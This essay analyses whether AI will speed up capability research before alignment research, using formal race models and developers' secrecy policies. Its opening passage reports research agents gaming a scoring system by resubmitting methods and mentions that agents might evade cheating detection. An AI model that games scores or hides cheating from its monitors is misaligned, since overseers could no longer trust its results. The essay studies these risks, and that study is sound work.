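### Why AI may speed up capability research first

Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and if researchers need many such runs to see them reliably, they could test far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of this cheating affected the reported results, but an agent that tried hard to avoid detection might succeed.

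In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that capability researchers can usually measure the result they want, so they can train a model, test it and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible after release, and they can't release it to find out. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these prove.

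Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criterion of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. People can't reliably train an AI to do them by rewarding answers they approve of, because the AI may learn to make errors that they don't notice. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment a company may discover them only after it has deployed a dangerous model.

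Combining the evidence is hard too. Suppose ten papers all find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption and are wrong only if it is wrong, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make this problem worse, because copies of one AI share training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to check it for cheating.

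An informal forecast that circulated among safety researchers predicted which kinds of AI research would become ten times faster first. It rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insights. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21 on a scale of 1 to 10, where a higher score means AI can speed up the work more easily. The author concluded that most capability areas would speed up before most safety areas.

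The individual scores are more informative than the averages. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and *AI control*, which looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm, scored 5.78. Both scored higher than research on better algorithms for the main stage of training, which got 5.37 because it needs so much computing power. The scores combine one person's judgement with ratings from chatbots, so small differences mean little.

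One critic of the forecast thought that once models could do most tasks that take a week, capability researchers would need a long time to find out whether a new model was better, while many safety experiments would still be short. Chen and colleagues fear the reverse, and the two views may each be true of different areas of research.

If AI is likely to speed up capability research first, safety researchers could try to change the order. Greenblatt and Stastny have proposed improving the skills that AI systems lack for alignment research, such as reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check. The systems might then be able to take over safety work before they acquire more dangerous abilities.

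A critical essay calls making AI better at alignment research a poor priority. Capability research needs the same skills, so an improvement would probably speed up both. For example, the phrase "let's think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers from a model, and it helped inspire the training of today's reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't easily speed up, such as campaigning for a pause. The critic also objects that developers would need to trust an AI before letting it do their alignment research, and they still can't reliably stop models from flattering users. Trust may be harder to obtain than skill, which tends to improve as models get stronger anyway. The critic doesn't claim to know whether such work would do more harm than good, but considers ordinary alignment research equally promising and less risky.

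### Which safety work speeds up

The arguments conflict less if we separate the kinds of work they describe. Repairing a known, measurable fault can be done largely in parallel, and AI can already do some of it, so Soares's argument hardly applies. Studying how real models behave can also be done in parallel, but only once the models exist, so it benefits from capability research that makes progress gradual. If alignment also needs a new theory of how minds pursue goals, Soares's argument applies fully until AI systems can do the theoretical work and people can check it. Someone must also decide whether a repaired model is safe enough to release. That decision might take only a few weeks, but Bowkis and colleagues think it is the part AI is most likely to get wrong without anyone noticing.

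Once AI speeds up some of a careful team's safety work, the parts it doesn't speed up soon make up most of the remaining time. In the earlier example, a shared 1.5-times speed-up in capability work left the careful team with a 4-month lead and 5 months of safety work. If AI does two of those five months' work ten times faster, 3.2 months remain and the careful team finishes first. If AI speeds up only one month's work, 4.1 months remain and the careful team loses by about three days.

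## Does a larger lead make a careful team safer?

In the examples so far, the careful team has refused to shorten its safety work, even when it lost by only about three days. A real team in that position might drop a few tests and finish first. Researchers use formal models of development races, in which teams can make this choice, to work out how safe the winner will be. In several of these models, a very large lead makes the winner safer. The models give different results for small leads and for advances that every team shares.

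### A race in which teams choose their own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

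A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI first and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the team's *enmity* towards that rival. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's capability lead Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The rival therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

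s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to win with the safest AI it can, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The rival could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. It expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win, so it gains nothing by rushing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival would rush, because it could expect nearly 0.3 from rushing and only 0.24 from letting the leader win.

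The table starts from those figures and changes the teams' capabilities, with enmity fixed at 0.6:

| Change | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Lead | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rival closes half the gap | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Both teams gain 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both capabilities grow 1.5 times | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
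| Only the leader's capability grows 1.5 times | 1.35 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |

An advance that adds the same amount to both teams' capabilities leaves the lead and the chance of disaster unchanged. But an advance that multiplies both capabilities by 1.5 widens the lead and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%.

### The same advance can widen a lead in capability and shorten it in months

This is compatible with the earlier example, in which a shared 1.5-times speed-up put the careless team ahead, because this result is about a lead in capability and the example is about a lead in time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets capability in the Armstrong model as how quickly a firm could develop the AI if it took no precautions. If the project takes 9 units of work, teams with speeds of 0.9 and 0.6 would need 10 and 15 months without precautions.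 After the speed-up, their speeds are 1.35 and 0.9 and they would need 6.7 and 10 months. The gap in capability has grown from 0.3 to 0.45, but the gap in time has shrunk from 5 months to 3.3.

The leader can still choose a higher safety level because its precautions now delay it much less. Before the advance, a safety level of 0.5 cut its speed from 0.9 to 0.4 and added 12.5 months to the project. Now the same level cuts its speed from 1.35 to 0.85 and adds 3.9 months. In the earlier condition's terms, capability work has sped up by a factor (k) of 1.5 and safety work by a factor (m) of about 3.2. The careful team in the earlier example, by contrast, had 5 months of safety work that the advance didn't shorten.

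The two models make opposite assumptions about safety work. For a given level of safety, Armstrong and colleagues subtract the same amount from every team's capability. That suits a precaution that uses a fixed amount of computing power, which a more capable developer could easily spare. A fixed number of months better describes a trial of the finished system that nobody can speed up.

A shared advance may also increase the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams are usually closer in capability when more teams compete. Raising the maximum to 1.5 cuts the risk with two teams to 52%. But if the same advance brings in three more teams, the risk is 75%, up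 from 67% before the advance. Bostrom later expected shared methods to put more developers close to the front, which would increase the risk in this model.

These figures assume that every team knows every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams don't know this, and it is often lower.

### A leader's safety depends on its rival

The teams in this model all have the same attitude to disaster. A lead makes a team safer, even if that team isn't unusually careful, because its rival has less to gain by rushing.

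The limit of Δ/e comes from the rival's choice, so e is the rival's enmity, not the leader's. Even a leader with no enmity can't win with a safety above 0.5 if its lead is 0.3 and its rival's enmity is 0.6.

To finish ahead of a thoroughly careless rival, the leader has to take even fewer precautions. The rival in the model is restrained by knowing that it would probably cause a disaster if it cut its safety to 0.2. But a team that doesn't believe in the danger might take no precautions whatever the leader does. Its score would then be its full capability of 0.6, and the leader, with a capability of 0.9, could finish first only with a safety below 0.3. If an advance multiplied both capabilities by 1.5, this limit would rise to 0.45. A larger lead still helps the careful team, but it would need a lead of 1 to be fully safe, compared with 0.6 against the rival in the model.

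Lowering enmity works as well as lengthening the lead. If the rival's enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a lead of 0.3 is enough for full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge or agree on common aims. Bova and colleagues studied a *windfall clause*, a promise by each firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so a firm has less to lose if its rival wins. If both firms pledge half the prize, and each minds the money going to the agreed causes only 20% as much as it would mind a disaster, Bova and colleagues' formula gives a drop in enmity from 0.6 to 0.33. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.9.

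### When cheaper computing makes everyone less safe

In the Armstrong model, full safety requires giving up one point of capability whether the AI is weak or strong, but a stronger AI may be harder to make safe. If the advance that multiplied both capabilities by 1.5 also doubled that amount to two points, the leader's safety would be 0.45/(2 × 0.6) = 0.375, down from 0.5 before the advance.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built this possibility into their model. Each team buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If Xₚ is the amount it spends on performance and Xₛ the amount it spends on safety, the results are

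p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the team's AI, and s is now the odds that the team doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 4, for example, mean an 80% chance of avoiding one. A measures how productive the team is at safety, and B how productive it is at performance. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing power. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

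A team's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a team with p = 3 beats a team with p = 1 three times out of four. The weaker team can win, which never happens in the Armstrong model when capabilities are known. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every team loses a fixed amount. The teams also pay for the computing power they use.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

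s = (A/B^θ) · Xₛ^α / Xₚ^(θβ)

If a team doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). They fall if θβ is larger than α, or in other words if

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a team starts with 4-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster, or an 80% chance. If θ is 1.5, doubling all the team's computing power lowers the odds to about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises them to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%.

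This calculation assumes that teams keep the same division between safety and performance, but they may change it when prices fall. Jensen and colleagues therefore used a computer to search for choices that no team would want to change, given the others' choices. They found that when teams are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ exceeds α/β.

A more efficient training method resembles a fall in the price of computing, so this result applies to many general advances. It is less hopeful than the earlier example, in which capability work and safety work both went 1.5 times faster and the careful team stayed in front. Cheaper computing helps safety work in Jensen and colleagues' model too, but the teams use some of the computing to build stronger systems, which need more safety work. If θ is high enough, the extra safety work isn't enough to meet that need.

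Nobody has measured θ for an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues suggested that the safety tax may be small or absent for driverless cars, because people are unlikely to buy one that isn't both safe and good at driving. The tax may be large for an AI agent that runs a company's computers for days at a time. Such an agent can do far more damage than a chatbot, and a customer may not notice a rare but dangerous fault before buying it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that there was far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

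The number of competitors may matter as well. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses once the market reaches a certain size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Spreading the same total resources over more firms in the model also shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk.

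### Helping one team

An advance that one team keeps to itself works like a subsidy because it lets that team do more with the same money. Jensen and colleagues lowered the price of computing for only one of two teams. Unless θ was low, the first price cuts made a disaster more likely, but as the price approached zero, the chance of a safe outcome approached 100%.

A team with a huge advantage can stop worrying about its rival and use its cheap computing for safety. This holds even if the team is no more careful than its rival, as long as it would lose something in a disaster. A small advantage doesn't relieve the competitive pressure in the same way. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the work, warns that a small lead can be especially bad because the team behind may sacrifice safety to catch up.

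The hopeful part of this result also assumes that a team only wants to beat its rivals. A team that also values having a more powerful AI, or having it sooner, may use part of its advantage to go faster even when nobody is close behind. Jensen and colleagues noted that the result would not be strictly true in that case.

A funder who can afford only a moderate subsidy may reduce safety by giving it to the more careful team. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies to two teams that differed only in how hard they believed safety to be. One team knew the true value of A, while the other overestimated A and so believed that safety needed less work. When only the winner could cause a disaster and the second team was confident enough, subsidising the first team was the better choice. When the two teams' beliefs were closer, it was sometimes safer to subsidise the overconfident team, and helping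 a team that was only somewhat more careful often reduced safety.

The two teams respond differently to falling behind. If the careful team gets a subsidy, its rival may cut safety to keep up. If the rival gets it instead, the rival is under less pressure, and the careful team doesn't cut its own safety as much.

The result also depends on who can cause a disaster. Suppose a careful team has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, a careless one has a 50% chance, and the careful team has a 70% chance of winning. A subsidy raises the careful team's chance of winning to 80%, but the careless team responds by cutting corners, and its chance of avoiding disaster falls to 40%. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the overall chance of avoiding one rises from 81.5% to 84%. If either team can cause one during the race, both must avoid it, and the chance falls from 47.5% to 38%. In Jensen and colleagues'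 model, a big enough difference in beliefs favours helping the careful team, but this rule holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster.

The advice changes again if the careful team is defined as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Jensen and colleagues tested this in an appendix, giving both teams the same beliefs about how hard safety is. Under many of the values they tried, subsidising the less careful team was safer. In one example, the careful team expected to lose twice as much, and helping its rival was better at every value of θ they tested. When they made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the careful team was better once θ was high enough.

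A funder might also consider how productive each team is, not only how careful. Jensen and colleagues compared teams with the same attitudes, one of which was better at turning computing power into performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive team is safer than subsidising its rival whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which stronger systems are harder to make safe. Subsidising the more productive team widens an existing lead and takes pressure off the team most likely to win, while subsidising its rival would narrow the gap. But in their example with the highest values of θ, it was safest to subsidise neither team.

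Jensen and colleagues tested these claims about prices and subsidies by solving the model for many combinations of values, and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. They did not prove the claims mathematically, and called them "robust observations" about the model rather than strict results. The model also assumes that the teams choose their spending once, at the same time, and that none can drop out of the race. The claims are more useful for showing that a common intuition can fail than for deciding which laboratory to fund.

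Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar danger in a model of states racing to deploy a risky technology. If the trailing state is weak, or only moderately hostile, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If the rivalry is intense and the trailing state is fairly capable, it is willing to gamble on the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a smaller lead always makes the winner less safe, unless the lead is still large enough for full safety. The trailing team in that model limits how careful the leader can be but never wins, so its recklessness causes no harm.

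### A lead runs out while the leader waits

In the models of Armstrong and Jensen and their colleagues, the race is settled in a single round. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Each firm seeks profit, which rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady speed that neither firm controls. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

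In this model, a lead gives the leader time to pause while safety catches up, but its rival keeps advancing at full speed. In one example, safety advances at speed 0.5, and the leader starts level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to stay level with safety, its rival closes the gap after 0.2 units of time.

If both firms keep pace with safety after the slowdown, they face no further risk. If both race instead, the leader has given up its lead for a short period without danger. Fudenberg and Koh calculated that it would then earn slightly less than if it had raced from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit). So a leader that expects its rival to race anyway may not use its lead for safety. It may also refuse to slow down if safety is already so far behind that catching up would take too long.

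Two self-interested firms can agree to go slowly only if racing is dangerous enough. In the simplest case, the risk per unit of time is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. That risk must be at least the difference between the firms' top speed and the speed of safety research, multiplied by the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together. Faster safety research therefore lowers the threshold. With a top speed of 1, a safety speed of 0.5 and a growth rate of 1, the threshold is 0.5. If a general advance doubled the firms' top speed but did nothing for safety research, the threshold would rise to 1.5, and firms facing a risk of 1 could no longer sustain a joint slowdown.

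*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about rival states, also found that a lead may make only the leader cautious. In its model, each state either pauses or continues with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race. When the gap is larger, the leader may rationally pause while the other state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind also chose the unsafe option more often.

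### Does capability research pay for safety?

A developer can also limit how much speed or usefulness it gives up for safety, and choose the precautions that reduce risk most within that limit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that does this. It takes the risks of AI seriously but believes it must keep going, perhaps because it has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up.

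If each further gain in speed is worth less to a careful developer than the last, making it more capable will lead it to put more effort into safety. As an extreme case, suppose a company can make 10 units of progress a month, needs 8 to keep its rival from catching up, and gains nothing from going faster. It can give up 2 units a month for safety. If an advance that its rival lacks raises its total to 12, it can give up 4.

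The best reason for a careful team to do capability research is that a larger lead could make it safer, but this depends heavily on the developer. A company that values each extra unit of progress as much as the last may use the whole gain to build a faster model. A company whose leaders think the risk is small may accept precautions only because its staff insist on them. Redwood Research suggests that, in the simplest case, valuable employees can obtain changes up to a certain total cost, and they will ask for the ones they think reduce risk most. But a gain in the company's capability doesn't necessarily raise that limit.

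The budget model fails altogether when the company tries to satisfy outsiders who judge safety differently than it does. If regulators want a particular test, the company will run it even if the same money would reduce risk more elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks these cases are plausibly more important than simple bargaining with employees who understand the risks. Campaigners may then do more good by asking for specific measures that outsiders can verify than by hoping a richer company will spend its money well.

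Redwood Research warns that the gain is smaller than it looks even for a reasonable developer, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. In the example, if the rival also becomes 20% faster, the company needs 9.6 units of progress a month to stay ahead instead of 8, which leaves 2.4 units for safety instead of 4. If the stronger systems also need 20% more safety work, the company is no better off than before the advance.

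## When does keeping a capability result secret help a careful team?

A company that finds a faster way to build AI loses part of the benefit when a rival gets the same method. It may therefore prefer *withholding*, which means keeping a result, or a model built with it, from other developers temporarily or permanently. For example, it might leave a training method out of its papers or use a finished model only for its own research.

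### Why openness narrows a lead

The best-known case for withholding comes from Bostrom's paper on openness. He expected the last stages of a race to superintelligent AI to be more competitive if developers were open, meaning that they released source code as promptly as practicable and published freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

In a close race, the leader has no time for safety work that can only be done once the system is finished, and it could fall behind if its safe AI performs worse than an unsafe one. A longer lead helps with both problems, and Bostrom added that the leader could use it to arrange a worldwide agreement that stops others from launching unsafe systems.

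The paper doesn't estimate the gap between the leader and the nearest follower. In his slides for a talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom suggested a couple of years with little openness and a few months with a lot. He put question marks after both figures, so they are best read as illustrations. With complete openness, the gap would be zero, and he expected "doom" if safety then required significant extra time or significantly reduced performance.

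Openness may also speed up the whole field. Bostrom expected safety work to gain less from openness than other AI work, since safety researchers were likely to share their results anyway. But he thought somewhat more openness would only modestly affect the pace of AI development, and he gave more weight to its effect on how close the race is.

In the talk, he nevertheless advised "openness for now", with the ability to stop sharing algorithms later. If the dangerous stage is still far off, anything a developer publishes today would probably have spread by then anyway. The developer can benefit from openness early and stop sharing when its lead begins to matter. But a reversible policy doesn't assure anyone that the developer will share the benefits of advanced AI.

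### How long must a secret last?

In the earlier example, the careful team has 24 months of capability work and 5 months of safety work left, while the careless team has 30 months of capability work left. If the careful team discovers the method that makes capability work 1.5 times faster, it will finish in 21 months whether or not it publishes the method. Publishing at once would let the careless team finish in 20 months instead of 30 and win by a month.

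Suppose instead that the careless team gets the method only after D months. It does D months of work at its old speed and the remaining C + L − D months of work k times faster, so it finishes after

D + (C + L − D)/k = (C + L)/k + D(1 − 1/k)

months. Each month of secrecy therefore delays the careless team by 1 − 1/k months. With a speed-up of 1.5, that is only a third of a month, because the careless team keeps working while it waits. Three months of secrecy delay it by one month, which produces a tie. The careful team finishes first if the secret lasts longer than that, or in general if

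D > (kS − L)/(k − 1)

To help the careful team, the secret must last longer than the number of months shown in the table. In every case, the careless team has 30 months of capability work left and the careful team's safety work takes 5 months.

| Speed-up | Careful team starts 6 months ahead | Careful team starts 2 months ahead | Careful team starts 2 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0 | 20 | Cannot finish first |
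| 1.5 times | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 times | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 times | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

A modest advance does little for a team with a short lead unless the team can keep it secret for most of a year or longer. When the advance is very large, the starting positions matter less because the capability work takes hardly any time. The team then has to keep the secret for about as long as the safety work takes, which is 5 months here.

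Withholding a result helps a careful team win if the team is ahead or close behind, its rivals don't find or obtain the result too soon, and the team spends the time it gains on safety. In the formula, the team always does the safety work. If a company instead releases its system as soon as it works, it will finish after 16 months and its secrecy won't have made anyone safer.

Under the formula, secrecy can help a careless team too. If the careless team makes the discovery and hides it for 12 months, it still finishes after 20 months, while the careful team finishes after 25 months instead of 21.

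A careful team could also leave its discovery unused until others find it. Both teams would then work at their old speed for D months, and each would finish D(1 − 1/k) months later than if the careful team had published. With a speed-up of 1.5 and a delay of 12 months, the careful team would finish after 25 months and the careless team after 24. The careful team would still lose, but safety researchers everywhere would have four more months to work. A developer may accept this if it wants to slow the field down, but it will not if it mainly wants to win.

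### How long do leads last in practice?

Nobody can measure directly how long AI companies' secrets last, because a company that has learned a rival's method has little reason to announce it. The closest proxy is how long followers take to match the leaders' results.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than it. The average lag rose to six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the score of the closed model it was catching up with.

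In the example, if the careful team starts six months ahead and the speed-up is 1.5, keeping the result secret for four months is just enough for the careful team to win. The careless team finishes after 21.3 months, about ten days behind. If the careful team starts only two months ahead, it loses.

The real gap may be longer than four months. Epoch AI noted that leading companies don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post comparing the two kinds of test, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. However, people who run private tests on Chinese open models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret. If those hosts run the models badly, the private tests make the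 gap look too large. The lag also depends on the task. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The lag between models is also an imperfect measure of how long a method stays secret. A follower may learn the method within weeks but then spend months getting the money and computing power to use it. Or it may match the leader by another route without ever learning the method. The lag is also measured from the release of the leader's model, when the leader may already have been using the method for months.

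The time open models take to catch up with closed ones varies a great deal. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared them on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The wait was much shorter for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of this kind, in September 2024 without explaining how to train one. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up on WeirdML.

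DeepSeek also published an account of how it had trained R1, which made the general approach available to everyone, and OpenAI could not prevent this. When several companies can find the same result, it stays secret only until one of them publishes it, so D depends on the most open of the capable rivals.

The gap between open and closed models is a poor guide to the gap between two leading companies, which can be much smaller. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later. They scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6, and the differences are well within the margin of error. The average gap between the best open and closed models was 8 points.

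Something similar happened that spring after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the same test from the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI can hardly have copied Mythos Preview in that time, so it must already have been close. Restricting a model can still limit who can misuse it during those weeks, but it gives a careful developer very little time for extra safety work before a rival has a comparable system.

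These figures also bear on Bostrom's advice to be open early and closed late. In the example, delays are permanent. A careless team that loses a month in the first year finishes a month later, so an early secret helps as much as a late one. If real delays were permanent, a series of secrets should have left the followers further and further behind. But Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months, and the later estimate was only slightly longer. Followers seem to make up much of the ground they lose, perhaps because copying a result is easier than producing it first. This supports Bostrom's view that a secret helps most near the end.

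### How rivals get a result anyway

Rivals can obtain a result that its discoverer never published, and the precautions that help depend on how they do it.

Independent rediscovery is the hardest to prevent. Several laboratories often work on the same problem with similar tools, and each may be only a few experiments away from the answer. A developer can avoid hinting at its method, but releasing a product shows competitors that some method works. After OpenAI released o1-preview, competitors knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense.

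Ideas also spread between companies when people change jobs, and Bostrom named the movement of staff and interns as an important way this happens. A researcher who leaves may take years of knowledge about which approaches failed, and no paper would have contained it. A company can tell fewer employees about a method, but the method then improves more slowly because fewer people are working on it.

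Theft is different because it can transfer a whole system at once. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, benefits from the method without having to understand it. Refusing to publish doesn't prevent this, so the company also needs good security. Without it, secrecy keeps the result from honest competitors and academic safety researchers but not from a rival that is willing to steal and may be careless in other ways too.

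Keeping a paper secret doesn't stop distillation either, because a competitor needs only the released model's answers. The developer would have to withhold its best model and give up the revenue from selling it, or at least watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

Bostrom pointed out that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so even after full publication its originator may be the only one to benefit for a while. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered it less dangerous to share papers and data than to share code, because a paper may leave out the many small settings that made a neural network work, and others can find its results hard to reproduce. A careful team can therefore publish part of a result and keep the rest secret. The value of a secret depends on how much sooner rivals would use the result if the team published it.

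### What developers have kept back

MIRI tried secrecy early, announcing in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". According to its *2018 Update* (2018), results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI worked on alignment theory, so it worried less about capability results than about *spillover*, the capability gains that others draw from safety research. It compared its potential discoveries to two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit to show how large the error might be. It doesn't speed up ordinary calculations, so a discovery like it would be safe to share widely. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers arrived at machine learning that can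 sort pictures of cats, even though it can't sort them by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its discoveries would resemble, and it thought finding out might take years.

MIRI also had a practical reason for its secrecy policy. It reported that its researchers held back from promising ideas because they worried about where the ideas might lead, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep everything secret. It expected the policy to speed up its research considerably, even after allowing for large drawbacks.

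Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying it was useful that an AI research organisation had taken this step, if only because others could learn from the consequences. The article also noted that OpenAI, in its own charter, expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

The consequences were hard to learn from. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the unpublished project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of training neural networks. Soares didn't know whether it failed because of the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He didn't blame secrecy, and MIRI continued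 to keep most of its other research private by default.

The team gave up partly because progress had been too slow. That counts somewhat against a secrecy policy meant to speed research up, but nobody knows how fast the work would have gone in the open. Because the research stayed private, outsiders can't judge whether a critic would have found the flaw sooner, or whether the results were ever dangerous enough to hide.

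Anthropic's early policy was closer to the case in the example, because the company was building models as strong as its competitors'. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up AI capabilities progress. It also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk, which had happened by March 2023.

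Anthropic gave up the chance to be first to market when it delayed releasing its chatbot, and it spent at least some of that time on safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the delay, in November 2022. Waiting may have kept Anthropic from starting the rush to release chatbots, but it didn't prevent the rush. Anthropic has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier, though a company can do that and still keep its training methods secret.

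Google DeepMind, by contrast, had a long tradition of open research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its rules for publishing research. The newspaper based its report on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

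A six-month embargo is longer than the average lag that Epoch AI measured for open models. The embargo could help DeepMind if it covers methods that competitors would otherwise take from DeepMind's papers. It would help less if competitors rediscovered those methods in the meantime.

DeepMind reportedly wanted to keep its competitive edge, whereas Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the field. Outsiders see fewer papers under either policy, so secrecy is weak evidence that a developer is careful. How the developer uses its extra months is better evidence, but that is also hard to see from outside. Krakovna noted that even verifying how much technical information a company shares is difficult.

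By 2026, leading companies were withholding finished models as well as papers. Epoch AI gave safety, commercial and competitive reasons for this, and a company can have all three for a single decision.

### What secrecy costs

One drawback of secrecy is that it makes a careful team's safety work worse. Bostrom argued that developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because safety is harder to measure. Outsiders who don't share the team's hopes can correct some of the resulting optimism, especially if they know how the system works.

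Reports about DeepMind suggest that once a company has a process for stopping papers, managers can use it on results that are merely embarrassing. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither kind of paper would have done much to help a rival build a stronger system.

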